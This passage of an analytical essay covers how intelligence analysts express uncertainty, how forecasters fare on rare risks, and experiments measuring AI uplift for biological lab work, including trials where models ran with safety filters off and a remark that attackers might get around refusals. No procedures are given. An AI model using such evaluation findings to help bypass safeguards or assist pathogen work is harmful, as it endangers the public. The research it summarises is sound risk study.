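Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, and may not state both in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" could easily conclude that an attack is unlikely, when the analyst may have meant that an attack is likely but the sources are poor.

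### What "low confidence" means

The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. It says only that confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgement and on how well the analyst understands the topic. This led to confusion, according to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released after a freedom-of-information request. Most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The 2002 estimate on Iraq had given "moderate confidence" to the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but didn't explain the term.

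For a threat with no track record, two agencies could read the same reports and give different confidence levels. One might say "moderate" because the laboratory tests were careful, and the other might say "low" because inferring an attack from laboratory results requires several assumptions. The paper's four options are to improve the guidance on confidence levels, make the concept more rigorous, replace it or do nothing. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency piloted a different system, which gave a percentage for the judgement and a letter for the quality of the sources, but discontinued it.

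The paper also gives an example of a combination that makes no sense: "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment". An analyst with such poor evidence shouldn't be almost certain of an invasion. But the analyst could reasonably say, with low confidence, that there is almost no chance of an invasion tomorrow. Countries rarely invade their neighbours on any given day, so an analyst who knows almost nothing about Sylvania can still give a low probability.

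Analysts can explain their confidence in an estimate by saying how far one good piece of new information would move it. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of a Sylvanian invasion at 3%, then hear that Sylvanian tanks are moving. An analyst who has watched many Sylvanian exercises might go up to 5%, while one who just started the job might go up to 40%. The newcomer's original 3% deserved much less confidence. Estimates for new threats are usually more like the newcomer's, and a decision-maker who knows this can plan to revisit the question soon.

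### No word for one in a thousand

The scale also has a gap at the bottom. Its lowest band, "remote," covers 1% to 5%, so it has no term for a risk of 1 in 1,000. An analyst who calls such a risk "remote" overstates it by a factor of 10 to 50, and leaving it out suggests that the risk is zero. If the event would kill a million people, a 1 in 1,000 chance means 1,000 expected deaths, while "remote" implies 10,000 to 50,000.

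Whether a risk is large enough for the scale also depends on the time period. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year is too small in a one-year forecast, but it adds up to nearly 5% over fifty years if it stays constant.

The directive does not stop an analyst from writing "about 1 in 1,000, which is below the lowest band". Justifying so low a figure is harder because, as Ord and colleagues warned, the analysis itself may be flawed. If the analyst knows little about the technique, it is more honest to write "below 1%, but we cannot say how far below".

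### Rewriting "there is no evidence"

"There is no evidence that this technique is a threat" could mean that analysts searched hard and found nothing, that nobody searched, that the technique doesn't work, or that no adversary wants it. The statement also doesn't specify the harm or the time period. If the technique were AI help in making a pathogen, an analyst following Directive 203 might rewrite the statement as follows. The probabilities are invented.

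> There is almost no chance (1–5%) that a group without state support will kill anyone in the next twelve months with a pathogen it made with AI help. This is our first assessment of the question. Our confidence in this judgement is low. We know of no such attack, but we have no sources inside the groups most likely to try one, and tests of AI models cover only part of the work. We assume that growing and spreading a pathogen still takes practical skill that a chatbot cannot supply, and that no violent group has recruited people with that skill. If either assumption is wrong, the risk is higher. The lack of known attempts could mean that a group is working in secret, but we think this is very unlikely (5–20%). We would raise our estimate if a violent group recruited trained microbiologists, or if novices with AI help completed the whole process in a laboratory trial. We would lower it if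 novices using current models kept failing in such trials.

The two probabilities have to be compatible. If there is a 10% chance that a group is working in secret, and such a group has a 20% chance of succeeding within the year, the chance of an attack is 2%, which falls in the "almost no chance" band.

The 2% figure in the rewrite is a guess, but the original sentence also implied one, since officials who read that there is "no evidence" of a threat will usually treat the risk as close to zero. When the guess is stated, they can ask whether a 2% chance is worth spending money on. They can also check the assumptions behind it. For example, an official who knows that a group has just recruited a microbiologist can see which part of the judgement is out of date.

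### Four techniques for thin evidence

Analysts use several structured techniques to find the assumptions, alternatives and indicators that such a judgement needs.

In a **key-assumptions check**, the analyst lists everything that has to be true for the judgement to hold, then asks why anyone believes each item and what would happen to the judgement if it were false. The aviation analysts' 1999 paper depended on the assumption that hijackers wanted to negotiate. Middle Eastern terrorist groups were already using suicide attacks as a main tactic, so a check might have shown that this assumption was weak.

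**Analysis of competing hypotheses**, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed, uses a grid of hypotheses and evidence. The analyst marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, then tries to reject hypotheses instead of looking for support for a favourite. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. A grid for the aluminium tubes could look like this:

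| Evidence | If the tubes were for enriching uranium | If the tubes were for rockets | Which use it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment centrifuges could use the tubes | Consistent | Consistent | Neither |
| They matched tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared | A surprising coincidence | Expected | Rockets |
| Iraq said they were for rockets | Expected, as a cover story | Expected, as the truth | Neither |

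**High-impact/low-probability analysis** supposes that an unlikely disaster has happened and works backward to how it could have happened. It is useful for finding weak points and early warning signs, but it doesn't measure the disaster's probability. It may even distort estimates of that probability, since a detailed story can make an event seem more likely, as Tversky and Kahneman found with the imagined invasion of Poland.

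**Warning indicators** are events that an analyst would expect to see if a threat were developing. Analysts list them in advance so that people know what to collect and can recognise it when it arrives. The 9/11 Commission describes the full method in four steps. Analysts think about how an adversary might launch a surprise attack, identify signs of the most dangerous possibilities, and collect intelligence on those signs where they can. The government then prepares defences against those possibilities, or at least ways to detect them earlier.

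### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

The directive sets out how to make a judgement, but following it doesn't guarantee that the judgement will be right. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made over about six years. Events that analysts had called 75% likely happened about 75% of the time, and most forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The errors came mostly from underconfidence, meaning that analysts put their probabilities too close to 50%. In Policy Options, Mandel and Barnes add that the underconfidence was greater on harder questions.

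A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which the researchers could translate into numbers. Those forecasts were also accurate and underconfident, and easy topics did not seem to explain their accuracy.

This is encouraging for ordinary intelligence work but weak evidence about threats with no track record, because checking very low probabilities takes an enormous number of forecasts. Suppose analysts give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. That result had a 37% chance if 1% was right and a 90% chance if the true figure was 0.1%, so it hardly shows which figure is better.

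Mandel and Barnes also found that an intelligence agency could correct for underconfidence by adjusting its forecasts after the analysts made them. Doing this for an unprecedented threat would be unwise. The adjustment might turn a 5% chance of attack into 2% because the same analysts had been too cautious about, say, foreign elections.

### Trials of competing hypotheses

Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses more directly, with disappointing results. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the technique or not, on a task with calculable correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what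 one already believes. Analysts who used it were also less likely to take account of base rates.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) had already reported how accurate the answers in the same experiment were. The analysts who did not use the technique were slightly more accurate than those who did. A statistical correction worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combining the estimates of different analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

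*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the grid's layout may be part of the problem. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to show confirmation bias, but the technique's usual layout, which is the other way round, did not reduce it. In a second study, most of the Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias in the first place.

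These trials gave people the hypotheses and the evidence, so they didn't test whether the technique helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which is arguably its main value when evidence is thin. The technique also favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is a particular problem with hidden threats because "they are hiding everything" is consistent with almost any evidence. An analyst who used the grid mechanically in 2002 could have rejected "Iraq has no weapons" because of a few bad reports, while keeping "Iraq is hiding its weapons" because nothing could contradict it. The grid also makes it easy to enter five reports from Curveball in separate rows, as if they were independent evidence.

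### Scoring compliance

ODNI has a rating scale for checking whether reports meet the nine standards. Raters score a report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on most of the standards. Tim van Gelder, whose research group studied the scale, reports that individual raters agreed poorly, though combining the scores of three independent raters gave reasonable agreement. ODNI also uses three people, but two agree on a rating and the third checks it.

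Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are measuring quality. Participants in the group's study worried that the scale encourages "box-ticking", in which a tired rater looks for a paragraph about assumptions without checking whether it includes the important ones. The scale's ratings broadly matched the judgements of van Gelder's colleagues, but he doesn't think anyone outside the agencies knows how well it works on real intelligence reports. The standards themselves could also become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief.

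It is unclear whether ODNI adds up the scores, and van Gelder explains why it shouldn't. Eight of the standards have numerical scores, so the maximum is 24, and a report with terrible logic could still get 21. Only the accuracy standard has no numerical score. A high total would therefore show that the analysts had described their sources and uncertainty well, but not that their conclusion was right.

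### More warnings, more false alarms

After a missed warning, officials usually want analysts to warn sooner. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that a more sensitive warning system reduces the risk of surprise but also produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive to warnings and bring back some of the risk. He concluded that reforms can reduce intelligence failures but cannot eliminate them.

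Real warnings are hard to pick out because they arrive among so many others. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. The following example compares two rules for passing reports to senior officials. Its figures are invented, and it assumes that one report in 10,000 is about a real plot.

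| | Strict rule | Sensitive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing on the real report | 50% | 80% |
| Share of the other reports that it passes on | 0.1% | 1% |
| False alarms that officials receive | About 10 | About 100 |

The sensitive rule is better at catching the plot, but only if officials still take its alarms seriously after many false ones. Israel had this problem in 1973. It partly mobilised its army in the spring because war with Egypt seemed possible, but no war came. That made another expensive mobilisation harder to justify in October, when Egypt and Syria were about to attack.

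To catch more real plots without raising more false alarms, analysts need evidence that better distinguishes the two, which specific indicators can provide. Thousands of people take flying lessons, but very few have suspected links to a terrorist group and want to learn to fly a large jet. An analyst looking for that combination in August 2001 would have had far fewer reports to read. But indicators cover only the attacks that somebody has thought of, so officials also need to watch more generally for surprises, which will produce more false alarms.

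## How accurate forecasters are about unprecedented risks

A forecasting tournament measures how well people assign probabilities to events. The organisers ask many questions with a deadline, such as whether a government will fall by December, and score the answers after it passes. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09 on that question, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

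In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics and economics. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. They grouped the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, called *superforecasters*, into teams to test one another's reasoning (*Asking Better Questions*, 2023). *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports results on more than 400 questions. The winning programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

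This is good evidence that some people forecast better than others, and that training, teamwork and pooling improve forecasts further. But the organisers chose questions that would resolve soon, about events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely. They left out questions such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people the next day. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested superforecasting teams on extreme risks. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises a much larger study of about a million forecasts. The study found that events happened about as often as the crowd predicted overall, but that the crowd's forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

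### Why rare events defeat the scoring

If an event has a true chance p and somebody forecasts f, the error adds (f − p)² to that person's expected Brier score.

| True chance | Forecast | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 |

A forecast of 1% for a 0.1% risk is ten times too high, which could easily change what a government spends on vaccines. But this error hurts the forecaster's score about 120 times less than saying 70% instead of 60% on an ordinary question. Someone who wants to win a tournament therefore has almost no reason to work on estimating small risks more accurately.

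Luck also matters more. Suppose Anna correctly gives 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters and Ben gives 1%. Anna gains about 0.0001 on Ben in Brier score for each disaster that doesn't happen. A single disaster puts Ben ahead by 0.018, and Anna then needs about 180 questions without a disaster to catch up. The chance of at least one disaster among the 100 is about 10%, so Ben has about a 10% chance of beating Anna with forecasts that are ten times too high.

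Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for questions about very unlikely disasters. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If Anna gives a disaster a 0.1% chance, Ben gives it 1%, and it occurs, Anna's penalty is 6.9 and Ben's is 4.6, whereas their Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 0.998 and 0.980. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a reason to think hard about the difference between 0.1% and 1%, although no scoring rule can make up for a lack of disasters to score.

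The alternative is to judge people by their short-range forecasts and trust the best of them on long-range questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed a way to do this through tournaments about threats to humanity's survival. Their plan helps only if people who are good at short-range questions are also good at long-range ones.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

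From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found large disagreements that hardly narrowed. For example, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

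By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
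|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

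The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore have come partly from general optimism about technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

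Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule's record is therefore little reason to rely on it for threats, since it would be right every year until a disaster happened and then miss the disaster.

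The correlations between short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk were all close to zero, so people who expected a catastrophe this century had been about as accurate as people who didn't. Neither side can therefore claim that the more accurate forecasters agree with it. The result is weaker evidence that no link exists, because thirty-eight questions measure individual skill only roughly, especially when several of them depend on the same surprise about AI, and rough measurement pushes any correlation toward zero. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

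### A survey about AI and epidemics

In July 2025, the institute published a study of a more specific threat. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached various abilities.

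| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block attempts to bypass safeguards, and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers, so the rise is less likely to reflect only the worries of people who work on biosecurity. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

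The experts' real estimate was not necessarily 1.5% once a model had passed the test. When they gave that figure, most of them believed the test was years out of reach, and they were probably imagining a system that was much more capable in other ways too. An early pass might mean that AI was advancing faster than they thought, which would raise the risk. Or it might mean that the test was easier than they thought and less closely connected to building a pathogen, which would be a reason to go back toward 0.3%.

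As Alexander (2026) discusses in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens, not how much the second event would *cause* the first. Fever patients in intensive care are more likely to die than other fever patients, but usually because doctors send the sickest people there. Similarly, experts may associate high test scores with danger without believing that the scores cause it.

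Whether the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%, a year without one is very likely, so the outcome in 2028 will hardly show which estimate was better.

### The laboratory trial they overestimated

Forecasters can be scored on an experiment much sooner than on an epidemic. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, while others could use only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe 77 people's predictions of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

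| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Each group had only four or five successes, but chance is unlikely to explain the forecasters' error. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the median superforecaster predicted, there would have been only about a 0.4% chance of so few successes in the AI group.

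The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they know the laboratory work best. They mainly overestimated how many beginners would succeed at all, perhaps because people who do a task every day forget how hard it is to learn. The superforecasters' estimates of how many would succeed were much closer. Judging by the medians, the virologists didn't expect an especially large effect from AI. With only 17 virologists, the comparison between groups is noisy, and Parry and colleagues warn against generalizing from one trial about whether forecasting skill beats expertise.

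Three months after their first answers, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and reconsidered the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. This time, a large outbreak meant one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

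A small change is defensible, because the trial tested beginners and mid-2025 models, while an outbreak could also come from trained scientists or a laboratory accident. Forecasters still considered the trial relevant. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. If half the beginners succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%. Forecasters expected lower success rates with AI, at 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

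The follow-up also narrowed the range of estimates. The middle half had initially run from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. But participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, and people can move toward the same wrong number, so their closer agreement isn't evidence that the new number is accurate.

### Test scores and practical effects

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Other forecasts have erred in the same two directions.

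In April and May 2026, the institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, to forecast a measure from the evaluation group METR. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that the best AI model can complete 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

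Forecasters were further off about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. AI had solved one by November. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

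AI has performed worse in practical work than tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The score-based estimates of how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and nobody has set them up for a computer to grade.

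The pattern has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions from 421 people, many of whom expected very rapid progress. They predicted most test scores well. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a hacking test, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%, and too high on one of the programming tests. They also badly underestimated a practical outcome, the combined annual revenue rate of three AI companies. They predicted $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

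People who expect rapid AI progress can also overestimate its speed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a rapid advance to superhuman systems. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

The 421 forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and the company raised it. The rating is the company's judgement of what its model could help people do. Nobody had observed the harm itself, so the change doesn't show that a practical effect came sooner than expected. It is more like the virology test result than the laboratory trial result.

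The two kinds of error don't simply cancel, because they affect different steps in the chain from a capable model to an attack. Analysts assessing the risk of an AI-assisted pathogen should therefore forecast each step separately. They should expect models to reach the next test score early, but ask for direct evidence that a high score helps somebody in a laboratory. The second part of this advice is based on only one trial of such help, so it could change quickly.

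### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks that even perfect accuracy on yes/no questions would not be enough, because such questions leave out how large an event's effects would be. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. His bet is consistent with his prediction because a fall, though unlikely, could be so large that the bet makes money on average.

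The same is true of disasters. A question about an epidemic that kills "at least 100,000" treats 100,000 deaths and 100 million as the same outcome. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from events above a threshold K as:

expected loss = K × P(loss exceeds K) + the sum of P(loss exceeds x) over every larger size x

Forecasting tournaments estimate the first term. With K at 100,000 deaths and the biorisk survey's estimate of 0.3% a year, the first term is 300 deaths a year. The second term depends on how quickly epidemics become rarer as they get larger. This is measured by the *tail index*, α, where doubling the size of a disaster makes it 2^α times rarer. When α is low, the distribution has a *fat tail*, so extreme cases account for much of the total harm. The following illustration uses the same 0.3% throughout and caps deaths at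 8 billion.

| Tail index α | How much rarer is an epidemic twice as large? | Average deaths, if there are at least 100,000 | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 150,000 | 450 |
| 1.15 | 2.2 times | 640,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 56 million | 170,000 |

Expected deaths vary by a factor of nearly 400, even though the yes/no forecast is the same in every row. Raising that forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% would multiply each figure by only five. Taleb and colleagues put the index for pandemics well below 1, so the last row would apply. Their estimate relies on historical death tolls, many of them very uncertain, and nobody knows whether deaths from engineered epidemics would follow the same distribution.

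Tetlock and colleagues reply that their programme was meant to improve the near-term judgements that intelligence analysts have to make anyway, and never tried to measure extreme losses. Some of those judgements can serve as early warnings of something worse. They illustrate the benefit with approximate curves for ordinary questions. To catch half of the real events, regular forecasters would have to raise a false alarm in 31% of the cases where nothing happens, and superforecasters in only 16%. Catching 84% of the events would raise those rates to 67% and 50%. Better forecasters therefore ease the dilemma that Betts described, in which a more sensitive warning system also produces more false alarms, but policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

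They also argue that Taleb can't avoid using probabilities. He accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, and a person who dismisses one story of catastrophe but acts on another has judged the second more likely, even without writing down a number. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story about genetically modified crops or a particle collider could stop the technology. As an example of a useful forecast, they ask what a US president might have done differently in late 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

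Taleb and colleagues object that a small error in a probability can correspond to an unlimited error in the size of the loss, so skill at estimating probabilities doesn't guarantee skill at estimating losses. They also doubt that changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would affect any practical decision.

Taleb is right that a single yes/no probability is a poor summary of a risk with a fat tail, and Tetlock's group doesn't really dispute this. But calculating expected loss still requires estimating a probability for each size of disaster. Taleb's preferred method, *extreme value theory*, estimates the tail from the largest past events. This works for floods and perhaps for natural pandemics. When a technique has never caused a disaster, there are no such events, so the analyst has to borrow a reference class or ask people for their judgement.

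### Asking about several sizes of disaster

One partial remedy is to ask forecasters about more than one size of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did this with the LEAP panel in May and June 2026. The smaller event was AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, so it may be possible to score this forecast fairly soon.

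The larger event was a catastrophe in which AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts gave separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| AI catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The ratio between the two columns has the same weakness as the biorisk survey's conditional estimates. The shape of the tail is also hard to infer from these answers, because an event could meet the lower threshold through financial damage without killing anyone.

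AI models now make such forecasts too. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In September the institute launched a dashboard of risk forecasts from four leading models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median probability of an AI catastrophe, on roughly the same definition, as 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with 0.3% and 2% from LEAP experts. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

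The models, like the superforecasters, have a track record only on ordinary short-range questions. They can answer far more questions than people can, but they have no more catastrophes to learn from. Alexander notes that AI forecasters, too, have underestimated AI progress.

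## What experiments show: AI help with laboratory biology

Researchers can measure whether AI would help someone prepare a biological attack before any attack happens. They randomly divide people into two groups, let only one group use AI, and compare their results; the difference is called uplift. Nobody can run this experiment on a real weapon, so researchers test parts of the work, or harmless tasks that resemble it, and then have to judge how far the results apply to a real attempt.

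### From test questions to real harm

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, each closer to an attack than the one before.

| Evidence | What people or models have to produce | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Answers to biology questions | Whether the person asking could use the answers |
| Planning exercises | A written plan, which experts grade | Whether the plan would work |
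| Hands-on trials | Working results in a laboratory, with harmless materials | Getting equipment, avoiding the police, and anything specific to a weapon |
| Real harm | An attack | Nothing, but no experiment can go this far |

A low score on a knowledge test is reassuring because a model that gets the biology wrong can't teach it, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because the user may not know what to ask or how to put the answer into practice. According to METR (2026), whose staff helped run the main laboratory trial, AI companies could until recently cite low scores to help rule out the risk. They no longer can, because models now outperform experts on most of these tests.

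The tests are also becoming more practical. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents matched or exceeded human experts at using biology software and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. The researchers checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory. If robots do more of the manual work, a user's clumsiness will matter less, but an attacker would still need access to a robot.

### The planning studies of 2024

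In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an exercise in which twelve teams of three planned a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That month OpenAI reported a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

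Peppin and colleagues reviewed this research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They argued that anyone who says AI increases biological risk needs a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it. They found the existing studies immature, often speculative and lacking in transparency, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

Their criticism of the methods was fair, and it applied equally to reassuring and alarming studies. The RAND teams used public models that refused some requests, and a determined attacker might get around those refusals. The conclusion about immediate risk is less relevant now because companies soon replaced the models it concerned. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude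 without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Human uplift trials*, 2025). The gain was large enough to contribute to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But groups this small give very rough estimates, and a grader can't tell from a written plan whether its author could carry it out.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest hands-on laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that had only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,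 with the safety filters switched off.

Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, but the staff told them only what to achieve, not how. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Before the trial, the team registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Together these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless.

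| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Five people completed all three core tasks with the internet alone, and four did with AI. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three tasks gives only 1.2%. The actual rate was higher because the tasks, like the steps of an attack, are linked. For example, people had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task.

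The clearest gain was in growing cells. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in AI's favour at least as large as the observed one about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% cutoff. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and met the cutoff, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding against 62.5% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

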